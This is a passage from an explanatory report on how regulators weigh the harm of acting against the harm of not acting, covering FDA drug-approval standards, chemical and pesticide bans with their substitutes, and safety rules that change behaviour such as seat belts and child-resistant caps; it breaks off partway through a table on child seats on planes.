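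If α is the chance that a useless drug passes and β the chance that an effective one fails, then:

expected harm per patient = ½ × α × c₁ + ½ × β × c₂

The full model also counts the harm done by the trial itself, since some volunteers take a useless drug and everyone else waits longer for an effective one. A lower threshold increases α and reduces β. At the best threshold, the expected harm from approving the drug equals the expected harm from refusing it. If p is the probability, after the trial, that the drug works, the expected harm is (1 − p) × c₁ from approval and p × c₂ from refusal. The agency should therefore approve the drug when p is greater than c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

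For pancreatic cancer, that means approving any drug with more than a 9 per cent chance of working. The table shows this minimum chance for five diseases, along with the severity scores, error rates and trial sizes that Montazerhodjat and Lo report.

| Disease | Severity | Minimum chance that the drug works | Best Type I error rate | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% | 1,027 |
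| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 13% | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 28% | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 58% | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual 2.5 per cent is far stricter than the best rate for the deadliest diseases and looser than the best rate for the mildest. In the revised version, Isakov and colleagues put the best rate at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

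Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer and half of them work. With the usual threshold and a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effective drug, the FDA would approve 45 drugs that work and about one that doesn't. With the model's threshold and trial size, it would approve 49 that work and 14 that don't. In the model, the second outcome is less than half as harmful as the first, because refusing an effective drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one.

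That factor of ten is probably too high. The model sets the harm of refusing an effective drug equal to the whole severity of the disease, which would be right only if the drug were a cure, and most new cancer drugs are not cures. If an effective drug removed only a tenth of the harm, the two errors would be about equally bad. The best Type I error rate for a trial of the same size would then be about 8 per cent, still well above 2.5 per cent.

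The prior probability that a drug works also matters a great deal. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60 per cent chance of working before the trial, the best error rate rises from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent. At that rate, the FDA would approve the drug even if patients taking it did no better than those on placebo. The prior would probably fall if approval became easier, because companies would submit weaker drugs.

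The finding that 2.5 per cent is too lax for prostate cancer depends on running a much larger trial. With 1,345 patients per group, enough for a conventional trial to detect 90 per cent of effective drugs, the model's formula gives a best error rate of about 4 per cent. So the model mainly implies that trials for milder diseases should collect more evidence.

Despite these objections, the right standard of proof still depends on the disease. As the UCLA Anderson Review explains, the FDA already uses its discretion to accept a higher risk of failure in drugs for patients with few other options. Montazerhodjat and Lo would make the weight given to each kind of error explicit. A board of patients and others would advise on the harm from each kind of error, and the FDA would keep the final decision.

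### What faster review did

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money. In return, the agency agreed to deadlines. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that the resulting earlier access to drugs was worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that at most about 56,000 years were lost to drugs submitted under the act and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They called this second figure an "extreme upper bound" because they had attributed every withdrawal to the act and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

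Philipson and colleagues estimated the economic value of earlier access, including the benefit to drug companies, and converted it into life-years, so the gain is not a count of lives saved. In a later summary, Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion, which implies $100,000 per life-year. They put the greatest possible safety cost at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, and the top of that range implies about $300,000 per life-year. At $300,000, the gain falls to between 60,000 and 103,000 life-years, and the lower end of that range is only just above the loss.

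The upper bound on harm is also doubtful. For Vioxx, the economists relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies had chosen to report to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. Graham's team cited a death rate of 44 per cent for such heart problems, so even its lower estimate of cases implies more than 38,000 deaths. If each person who died lost 16 years of life, Vioxx alone took over 600,000 life-years, about twice the highest estimate of the act's benefit.

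The act should be blamed only for the extra harm from earlier approval, not for all of those deaths, because the FDA might well have approved Vioxx later under the old system. An FDA official also dismissed the deaths as the product of a mathematical model. Still, the calculation shows that the harm from one widely used drug can outweigh the gains from many good decisions. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* points out that no drug would win approval on evidence as weak as the evidence for the FDA's own policies.

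In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. The last-minute approvals had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Withdrawals were so rare, though, that the true figure could have been anywhere from just above one to more than 20. FDA staff disputed the data and Carpenter's team corrected some errors, but a fuller analysis in 2012 again found more safety problems among last-minute approvals. This is evidence against rushing to meet a deadline, but it doesn't show that a well-staffed agency with shorter reviews makes worse decisions.

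Studies conflict on whether faster reviews make drugs less safe. The economist Mary Olson found in 2002 that each month cut from a drug's review was associated with about 1 per cent more reports of serious side effects and 2 per cent more reported deaths. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no such link in 2008, but they found fewer reports of serious side effects for drugs that had been sold abroad first. If they are right, the drug lag had a benefit that its critics overlooked, because American officials could learn from other countries' mistakes, as they did with thalidomide.

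### Accelerated approval

Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease before showing that it helps patients live longer or feel better. The company only has to show that the drug affects a *surrogate endpoint*, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

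Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, report that the FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Half became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. Early successes included drugs for HIV. They cite a study that attributes 263,000 extra years of life among 911,000 patients to early access to cancer drugs, an average of about three and a half months per patient.

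The health data company Flatiron Health, summarising a 2023 study, reports 65 accelerated approvals for cancer treatments from 2009 to 2022, of which 15, or 23 per cent, were withdrawn for lack of proven benefit. That share isn't necessarily too high. In the earlier example of 100 pancreatic cancer drugs, 63 passed the model's best threshold, and 14 of those, or 22 per cent, were useless. An agency that never had to withdraw such an approval would probably be rejecting too many good drugs.

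A low withdrawal rate can also mean that required studies are unfinished. Mezher (2018), in *Accelerated Approval in Oncology*, describes an FDA review of the first 25 years of accelerated approval for cancer drugs. Companies had withdrawn 5 per cent of the drugs from the market, but had not completed the required studies for 40 per cent of the approved uses. In 2022 federal inspectors found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished trials, 35 had trials that were past their original completion dates.

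Meanwhile, patients keep taking the drugs. The regulatory news service RAPS reported on a study of three cancer drugs that later failed their confirmatory trials. While these were on the market, more than a quarter of patients with the relevant cancers received an accelerated-approval drug instead of standard care. Doctors do seem to respond to trial results. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research in which use fell after a negative trial, even though the drugs stayed on sale for other cancers.

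The fiercest dispute was over Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2021 despite great uncertainty about whether it worked, and three of the agency's outside advisers resigned. Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe the reforms that followed. A 2022 law let the FDA require companies to have a confirmatory trial under way before approval, and gave it a faster way to withdraw drugs that fail. The agency has since said labels must explain what remains uncertain about a drug's benefit. For cancer drugs, the median time from accelerated approval to withdrawal had already fallen from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024.

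### Evidence standards in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that the agency would generally require one pivotal trial for a new drug instead of two. The two-trial standard dated from the 1960s, BioPharma Dive reported. In theory, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. An effective drug with a 90 per cent chance of passing each trial has an 81 per cent chance of passing both.

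In practice the change is smaller. The law has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, according to *One and Done*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 onward the most common number of supporting studies was one. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former senior FDA officials nevertheless criticised how the agency developed and announced the policy.

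Another law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), notes that the new default also covers common diseases. That is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian analysis, which supports accepting weaker evidence for deadly diseases and requiring more for milder ones. The FDA's work on rare diseases fits the analysis better. In the same month, the agency proposed a framework for treatments tailored to individual patients, and in October it announced a wider review of what evidence is realistic when few people have a disease (FDA, 2026).

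The agency also published draft guidance on Bayesian trials in January 2026. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on the draft, notes that the draft's first proposed method for designing a trial is still to control the Type I error rate. Makary has since resigned. Gardner (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, that some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term, so these policies may well change again.

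### Why the two errors can be compared

Drug regulators make the same kind of decision many times. The FDA approves around 50 new drugs a year, so researchers can find out how often approved drugs fail and whether a rule change made failure more common. Someone deciding whether to delay advanced AI has no such record. Even for drugs, the record is better on approvals than on refusals, because a drug that never reaches the market produces no further evidence about the patients it might have helped.

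When a trial assigns patients at random, those who don't receive the new drug show what would have happened without it, a baseline Peltzman had to guess. Companies also test drugs in stages, usually on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then several thousand, so that a common and serious side effect harms few people before someone notices it.

Trials can still miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a one in four chance of seeing a single case. If five million people then take the drug, it harms about 500 of them. Officials can limit the harm from a mistaken approval by withdrawing the drug, but how much they limit it depends on how quickly they discover the problem. Vioxx was on sale for more than five years before it was withdrawn.

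## Bans on pesticides and chemicals, and what replaces them

When Vioxx went off sale in 2004, the people who had taken it were still in pain, and many switched to another painkiller. Bans on pesticides and industrial chemicals work similarly. People still need something to do the banned product's job, so the ban's effect on health depends on what they use instead.

Suppose a solvent for cleaning machinery kills 100 workers a year, and the government bans it. Firms that did 70 per cent of the cleaning switch to a second solvent, which is 80 per cent as deadly and so kills 56 workers a year. Firms that did another 20 per cent switch to hot water, which harms nobody. The rest stop cleaning their machines, and six people a year die in the resulting fires. The ban therefore saves 38 lives a year rather than 100. If the second solvent were more than about a third deadlier than the first, the ban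 would cause more deaths than it prevented.

A *regrettable substitution* happens when people replace a banned product with one that proves as harmful or worse. Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in hard plastics and the coating on till receipts, mimics the hormone oestrogen. As governments restricted it and shoppers avoided it, many manufacturers switched to a closely related chemical, bisphenol S (BPS). In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed the laboratory studies and found that BPS was about as hormonally active as BPA.

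The American switch from cyclamate to saccharin also looked regrettable for years, because saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats. Researchers later concluded that it did so through a process that doesn't occur in people, and in 2000 the US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens.

### DDT and malaria in KwaZulu-Natal

For about fifty years, South African health workers sprayed the insecticide DDT on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest. The spraying eliminated *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that lives mostly indoors and spreads malaria efficiently. But DDT lasts for decades in the environment and builds up in wildlife and breast milk, and many residents disliked the marks it left on their walls. In 1996 the government switched from DDT to pyrethroids, a newer class of insecticide. According to the Mail & Guardian (2002), the main group lobbying against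 DDT was a coalition of a wildlife charity and agrochemical companies.

The newspaper reports that South Africa recorded 11,000 malaria cases in 1996, 22,000 in 1997 and 62,000 in 2000. The province of KwaZulu-Natal, on the border with Mozambique, suffered most. It had about 600 cases in 1991–92 (Duffy and Mutabingwa, 2005, *Rolling Back a Malaria Epidemic in South Africa*). *High levels of imported asymptomatic malaria but limited local transmission in KwaZulu-Natal* reports that the province had more than 40,000 cases and over 300 deaths in 2000.

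People often cite this epidemic as proof of what happens when a government stops using DDT, and part of the evidence is strong. In 1999 researchers found *A. funestus* inside houses that health workers had sprayed with pyrethroids. The mosquitoes were resistant to pyrethroids, but DDT still killed them.

At the same time, the malaria parasite was becoming resistant to sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, the province's standard drug. *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden* (Barnes, Durrheim and colleagues, 2005) reports that by 2000 the drug cured only 11 of 98 patients in a trial. The other patients could still infect mosquitoes, whichever insecticide was on their walls. Drug resistance would probably have increased the number of cases even if the government had kept DDT.

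The recovery is just as hard to attribute to one cause, because three measures began within ten months of each other.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1988 | KwaZulu-Natal adopts sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine as its standard drug |
| 1996 | Pyrethroids replace DDT |
| 1999 | Researchers find pyrethroid-resistant *A. funestus* in sprayed houses |
| March 2000 | DDT returns, but only in traditional houses of mud, reed or wood |
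| October 2000 | House spraying begins in southern Mozambique |
| January 2001 | A new drug, artemether-lumefantrine, replaces sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine |

Barnes and colleagues collected records from three hospitals and a clinic in the worst-affected district. Malaria deaths there fell by 89 per cent between 2000 and 2001, and by 2003 outpatient cases had fallen by 99 per cent. The new drug cured 97 of 98 patients. They concluded that nobody could accurately determine how much the drug and the spraying had each contributed, and that each would have achieved less without the other.

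Malaria cases usually rise in December, but in December 2000 they fell, even though heavy rain in November had given mosquitoes more places to breed. The new drug can't explain this, because clinics didn't start using it until January. In 2001 the Mamfene area had almost twice as many cases as the other areas where *A. funestus* had returned. Only 42 per cent of its buildings were of the kind that received DDT, compared with more than half elsewhere. Mamfene also had more buildings than any of the other areas, but not enough to account for the extra cases.

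The switch from DDT to pyrethroids probably caused a large part of the epidemic, but it would be wrong to blame it for the whole rise from 11,000 cases in 1996 to 62,000 in 2000. The correct baseline is the number of people who would have caught malaria in 2000 if their walls had still been sprayed with DDT and the drug had still failed nine patients in ten, and nobody knows that number.

Officials had chosen the replacement with some care. Before the switch, researchers had compared a pyrethroid with DDT in South African houses, and the pyrethroid performed well. But they tested it against *Anopheles arabiensis*, the main malaria mosquito still in the area. DDT had eliminated *A. funestus*, so a local trial could not show what would happen if that species came back with resistance to pyrethroids.

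DDT may also do harm. Corin and Weaver (2005), in *A risk analysis model with an ecological perspective on DDT*, tried to weigh that harm against malaria for South African infants. They assumed that malaria would kill 12 of every 1,000 infants, and their best estimate was that DDT would kill 51, by shortening the time mothers can breastfeed and by causing premature births. If both effects were a tenth as large, DDT would kill about five, and spraying would save lives on balance.

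The malaria figure is just as doubtful because it assumes that malaria causes a fifth of all infant deaths, which is far too high for South Africa in a normal year. Corin and Weaver recommended considering insecticide-treated bed nets instead. Comparing DDT with other ways of preventing malaria makes sense, but the nets of that time were treated with pyrethroids, the same class of insecticide that had just failed when sprayed on walls.

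### The American asbestos ban of 1989

Asbestos resists heat, which made it useful in brakes and insulation, but breathing in its fibres can cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases decades later. In 1989 the EPA banned almost all asbestos products, in stages that ran to 1997. It estimated that over thirteen years the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less, and cost $450 million to $800 million. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

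The law at the time required the EPA to use the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection. The judges objected that the agency had compared only "two static worlds", one with no new regulation and one with no asbestos manufacture, without calculating how many lives stricter workplace controls would save. Brakes and similar products accounted for about 102 of the lives the EPA expected to save, nearly three-quarters of the total. The companies challenging the ban argued that workplace controls could reduce exposure by as much as 90 per cent. If that was right, and if deaths fell in proportion to exposure, controls alone would have saved about 92 of those 102 lives, and the ban would have saved only about ten more.

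The EPA had also refused to estimate the harm from substitutes, even those it knew could cause cancer. It argued that asbestos was a serious, well-understood danger and that regulators should not wait for somebody to measure the risk of every replacement. The court answered that "a death is a death", whichever product causes it. But the EPA had to compare the risks only once somebody produced credible evidence that a likely substitute was dangerous. It did not have to find and test every possible substitute.

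For brakes, such evidence came from a study that the EPA itself had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The court thought a ban seemed reasonable for new cars, which manufacturers were already designing around asbestos-free brakes. But older cars had brake systems designed for asbestos, and the study found that safe replacements might not be available soon. The EPA had relied on another agency to regulate asbestos-free brakes later, but the court pointed out that this might be an engineering problem that regulation alone could not fix.

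Wiener cites this case to support the claim that banning asbestos might increase road deaths, but the court found only that the EPA had failed to investigate that danger. Road deaths per mile driven in the United States continued to fall over the following decade as asbestos-free brakes became standard. A large increase in brake failures is therefore unlikely, though a small one among older cars wouldn't show up in these figures.

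The court's reasoning about water pipes is less convincing. The EPA expected a ban on asbestos-cement pipe to save three or four lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million. The judges weighed this against an estimate that factories making PVC plastic, the most likely substitute, caused up to 20 cancer deaths a year. But that figure covered all PVC production, and only the additional PVC needed to replace asbestos pipe should count against the ban. The EPA provided more relevant evidence when it admitted that making PVC pipe might carry about the same cancer risk for an individual as making asbestos pipe. If so, the ban might have done little to reduce cancer among people living near or working in the factories.

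### What happened to asbestos afterwards

ELR's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a legal summary, reports that the court clarified its ruling that November, leaving the asbestos ban in force only for products that nobody was making, importing or processing when the EPA issued the rule in July 1989. American companies continued to abandon asbestos, largely because they feared lawsuits. The EPA did not propose another ban until 2022.

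In the meantime, Congress had changed the law. Since 2016 the EPA has not had to choose the least burdensome measure, but before banning a use it must consider whether safer and practical alternatives will be available. *EPA Finalizes Asbestos Ban* (2024), from ASDWA, an association of state drinking-water officials, notes that the new asbestos ban was the first rule the agency completed under the amended law.

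The EPA's 2024 rule bans the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. These uses include replacement car brakes, some gaskets, and the diaphragms that eight factories used to make chlorine. Water companies need chlorine to kill germs, so an immediate ban on the diaphragms might have endangered drinking water. The EPA banned imports of asbestos for diaphragms at once but gave the factories years to convert. Six of the eight must finish within five years.

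The factories can switch to asbestos-free diaphragms or to membrane technology. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the EPA acknowledged when it proposed the ban that the membranes reportedly contain more PFAS, a group of very long-lasting chemicals, some of which harm human health. It asked the public for monitoring data. In 1989 it had declined to estimate such a risk.

In 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would reconsider the asbestos ban, then dropped the plan three weeks later (Borst, 2025, *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban*). On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had overturned the 1989 ban, dismissed every challenge to the new one (*Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, 2026). It ruled that neither the industry groups, who thought the ban too strict, nor the unions and health groups, who thought it too weak, had properly shown that the rule harmed them.

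According to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026), the asbestos rule therefore stands as written. But the judges did not consider whether the EPA had assessed the risks correctly. Two months earlier, the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule on the solvent methylene chloride (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*), so the EPA can't assume that its next chemical ban will survive.

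### Pesticides and suicide in Sri Lanka

In the early 1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, and many of those who died had swallowed pesticides kept at home for farming. These suicide attempts are often impulsive, and survival depends heavily on which pesticide is within reach. Officials therefore banned the deadliest products and left farmers with less toxic ones.

One of the early bans led to a regrettable substitution. In 1995 the government banned monocrotophos and methamidophos, the last insecticides on the market in the World Health Organization's most toxic class. Endosulfan replaced them. The WHO rated it only moderately hazardous, but hospitals soon saw many patients with prolonged seizures, many of whom died. The government banned endosulfan in 1998.

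Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues (2008), in *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning*, report that pesticide suicides and the overall suicide rate both fell by 40 to 50 per cent between 1995 and 2002. In the hospitals they had studied earlier, the number of people arriving with pesticide poisoning did not fall, but fewer of them died, as one would expect if people were still poisoning themselves but with less deadly products.

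The pesticide industry and some agronomists had warned that such bans would damage harvests or raise prices. In 1988–1990, the banned insecticides monocrotophos and methamidophos made up 60 to 75 per cent of Sri Lanka's imports of organophosphates, the main group of insecticides. Manuweera and colleagues compared Sri Lanka's yields of its main crops with those of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh between 1980 and 2005, and also examined rice and 13 vegetable crops within Sri Lanka. They found no drop in yields after either ban. Rice became more expensive to grow, but the increase matched the fall in the currency and did not speed up when the bans began.

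Yields vary so much from year to year that these data could hide a small loss. The lead author also worked for the government office that registers pesticides, which had an interest in showing that the bans did no damage. Still, a large loss would have been hard to miss, and there is a good explanation for why none appeared. The agriculture ministry had made sure that farmers had an affordable alternative for each crop.

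In 2021 Sri Lanka's government suddenly banned imports of all synthetic fertilisers and pesticides without good alternatives in place. The next main rice harvest fell by more than a third. Lack of fertiliser was probably the main reason. The government abandoned most of the policy within months.

Between 2008 and 2011 the country phased out three more pesticides, dimethoate, fenthion and paraquat. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* uses police records to show that pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people between 2011 and 2015. Suicides by other methods rose only from 9.9 to 10.1, which offset about a twentieth of the decline. In 2015 there were an estimated 937 fewer pesticide suicides (range 574 to 1,389) than expected from the trend before the bans.

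Other pesticides did partly replace the banned ones in suicides. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* reports that two insecticides, carbosulfan and profenofos, accounted for 7 per cent of pesticide suicides in one group of hospitals in 2002–2008, but 56 per cent in rural areas in 2011–2016. Deaths from these two probably rose too, since their share grew about eightfold while the national total only halved. But that increase was much smaller than the fall in deaths from the banned products.

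### Assessing alternatives before a ban

An *alternatives assessment* compares a hazardous chemical with its possible replacements before anyone switches. The US National Research Council published a detailed method in 2014. Analysts first ask what the chemical is used for, because that use may be unnecessary. A shop that stops printing receipts, for example, needs neither BPA nor BPS. They then list the possible replacements, rule out those with serious known hazards, and compare the rest on exposure, performance and cost. They also look for harm at other stages, such as manufacture and disposal.

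People do not always choose the safest replacement. Sri Lankan farmers had several less toxic options in 1995, but many bought endosulfan. To calculate the effect of a ban, regulators need to predict what users will buy instead, and that may depend more on price and habit than on safety. They may also need to restrict a dangerous substitute at the same time.

The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, includes a simple version of such an assessment. It allows countries to use DDT against malaria where "locally safe, effective and affordable alternatives are not available". The word "locally" matters because an insecticide that works in one district may fail in the next if the mosquitoes there are resistant.

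An assessment is least reliable when scientists have barely studied the replacement. An untested chemical has no recorded hazards, so it can look safer than one with a long list of known effects. Suppose a chemical kills 100 people a year, and analysts think its replacement has a 70 per cent chance of being harmless, a 20 per cent chance of killing 100 and a 10 per cent chance of killing 500. The replacement will most likely prove harmless, but its expected toll is 70 deaths a year, so the ban saves only 30 lives a year on average. If the chance of 500 deaths were 17 per cent and the chance of no harm 63 per cent, the expected toll would be 105, and the ban would increase deaths on average. Analysts can seldom estimate these chances precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

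Chemists can sometimes guess the danger from a substance's structure. BPS closely resembles BPA, which should have been a warning. Regulators can use such resemblances to restrict a whole family of chemicals at once. The European Union partly did this in December 2024, when it banned BPA from food packaging and extended the restrictions to other bisphenols it had classified as hazardous. But banning a whole family can also remove its safe members and push manufacturers towards chemicals that scientists understand even less.

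If testing can't show beforehand how harmful a replacement is, regulators can allow it and watch for harm. Sri Lanka corrected its mistake with endosulfan within three years because poisoned patients reached hospital within hours and doctors could often find out what they had swallowed. If a replacement causes cancer after thirty years, as asbestos can, millions of people may breathe it in before anyone notices the harm.

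## Safety rules that change behaviour or move people to a riskier activity

Many safety rules leave a product on sale but change how people behave. Drivers who feel protected by a seat belt may drive faster, which economists call a *behavioural offset*. To measure it, researchers need to know whether protected people take more risks. A rule or a scare can also push people into a different activity. A family that can't afford an extra plane ticket may drive instead, and driving is usually more dangerous. Measuring this effect requires knowing how many people switch and how much more dangerous the new activity is.

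### Seat belts and the Peltzman effect

In 1966 the US government began requiring seat belts and other safety features in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without them. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the rules had not reduced road deaths.

In his model, drivers want to arrive quickly and unhurt. A seat belt makes crashes less harmful, so driving faster reduces the driver's safety by less than it did before, and the driver may give up some of the added protection to save time. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) explain in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* that the theory can't predict how much protection the driver will give up. A driver might go no faster and be much safer, go fast enough to cancel the benefit, or even end up less safe than before.

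Seat belts don't protect pedestrians and cyclists, so faster driving only harms them. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 people in vehicles and 5,000 others died on American roads each year. Suppose a device cuts an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 20 per cent. If people drive as before, it saves 7,000 lives a year. If they have 10 per cent more crashes, 30,800 occupants and 5,500 others die, and the device saves only 3,700 lives. If they have about 21 per cent more crashes, the device doesn't reduce total deaths.

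Peltzman used the pattern of road deaths before 1966 to predict how many people would have died without the rules, and found that about as many had died with them. The rules seemed to have saved some occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths. In his short book *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he was more cautious, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

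Other researchers soon disagreed. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited studies in which seat belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the direct benefit of the devices was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with better data and found little or no offset. Peltzman later told an interviewer, in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that the study was "a primitive piece of work" and that he would ask a student to redo it. He still thinks every regulation provokes some offsetting behaviour, and says the debate is about how much.

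### Better tests of the theory

A simple comparison of belt use and deaths can misleadingly suggest that belts cause deaths, because people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, avoided this problem by using the laws that nearly every American state adopted between 1984 and 1997. They estimated how much each law increased belt use, and then how deaths changed as a result.

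They found that seat belts clearly saved occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the federal government had predicted.

Faster driving could explain part of that gap. If belted drivers had more crashes in which they hurt only themselves or their passengers, a test based on pedestrians would miss the increase. But the government may also have overestimated how well belts work in real crashes, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

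Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent. Their main estimates again showed no increase in deaths among people outside the vehicle. But when they gave populous states more weight, these deaths rose in three of four versions after states moved from weaker to stronger enforcement. A small offset is therefore possible, but the better data have not shown the complete offset that Peltzman reported.

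The evidence on airbags and antilock brakes is weaker. Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Cautious drivers were more likely to buy cars with these features, which can make the features look more effective than they are. After allowing for this, they found no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster.

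That conclusion is too strong for airbags. Airbags don't prevent collisions, so if they had made drivers reckless, drivers with airbags should have had more collisions. The study found no significant increase. Its sample also included only 32 accidents with a possible or definite injury, too few to detect a moderate benefit. The results are therefore consistent with the earlier airbag calculation, which assumed that the same crashes would have happened without airbags.

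Antilock brakes are more likely to produce a large offset, because they are meant to prevent collisions and drivers can feel them working. In the 1980s, researchers in Munich compared taxis with and without antilock brakes. The two groups had about the same number of accidents, and the drivers with antilock brakes drove more aggressively.

In motor racing, riskier driving may even have cancelled the whole benefit of safety changes. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Racing drivers know exactly how well protected they are and win by going faster. An ordinary commuter with a seat belt has much less to gain from extra risk.

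A net-risk test counts the extra deaths from faster driving but not the time saved. Rascoff and Revesz give the example of drivers who go 65 miles an hour instead of 60 once they have seat belts. If only the drivers are in danger, the time saved may leave them better off even if they are no safer, but this argument fails for any pedestrians they hit.

### Child-resistant caps and the lulling effect

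From 1972 American regulators required child-resistant caps on aspirin, and later on most prescription drugs. In 1984 Kip Viscusi, an economist who thought the FDA too cautious, reported that the caps had not significantly reduced aspirin poisonings among young children. He blamed a "lulling effect". Parents seemed to be taking less care, and some left the caps off because they were hard to open. He also attributed about 3,500 extra child poisonings a year to parents becoming careless with other painkillers too.

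Rascoff and Revesz point out that the spillover could equally be beneficial, because a cap that is hard to open might remind parents that medicines are dangerous and make them more careful with everything in the cupboard. Viscusi's explanation also requires parents to underestimate the remaining danger, whereas critics of regulation usually complain that people worry too much about small risks. Rascoff and Revesz accept that the side effects may have been harmful in this case but see no reason to expect the same of other safety rules.

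Later estimates of deaths are much more favourable to the caps. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the agency that enforces the rule, estimated in 1996 that caps on prescription drugs had prevented about 460 child deaths between 1974 and 1992, a reduction of up to 45 per cent. In 2002 he estimated that caps on aspirin had prevented about 90 more between 1973 and 1990. His employer had an interest in the result, and any such estimate depends on separating the effect of the caps from the effects of better medical care and falling aspirin use. But because he compared actual deaths with the number expected without caps, his figures already account for any deaths caused by carelessness with the capped bottles.

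Rodgers's figures imply that child-resistant caps prevented nearly 30 deaths a year, but they don't include poisonings from other products. If Viscusi's 3,500 extra poisonings were real and one in 1,000 killed the child, they would have caused three or four deaths a year. The lulling effect therefore probably offset only part of the benefit, if any, and the caps passed a net-risk test.

### Child seats on planes

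US airlines let children under two fly free on an adult's lap. In a crash a parent can't hold on to a baby, so safety campaigners have long wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require a separate safety seat for each child. Families would then usually have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead.

Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, calculated how many families could switch from flying to driving before the rule caused more deaths than it prevented. Children under two boarded American flights about 6.5 million times a year. On average, 27.7 people died per 100 million boardings, and 30 per cent of those deaths were in crashes that somebody survived. The researchers assumed that in those crashes a child in a safety seat was half as likely to die as the average passenger, and a child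 on a lap was 1.25 times as likely.

A family of three would drive an extra 300 miles for each boarding it gave up. The average road death rate was 1.5 per 100 million vehicle-miles. The researchers multiplied this by 1.5 because the car would be fuller than average, and by about 0.29 because parents of small children tend to drive sober and on safer roads. The table shows the calculation with their inputs.

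| Effect | Calculation | Deaths a year |
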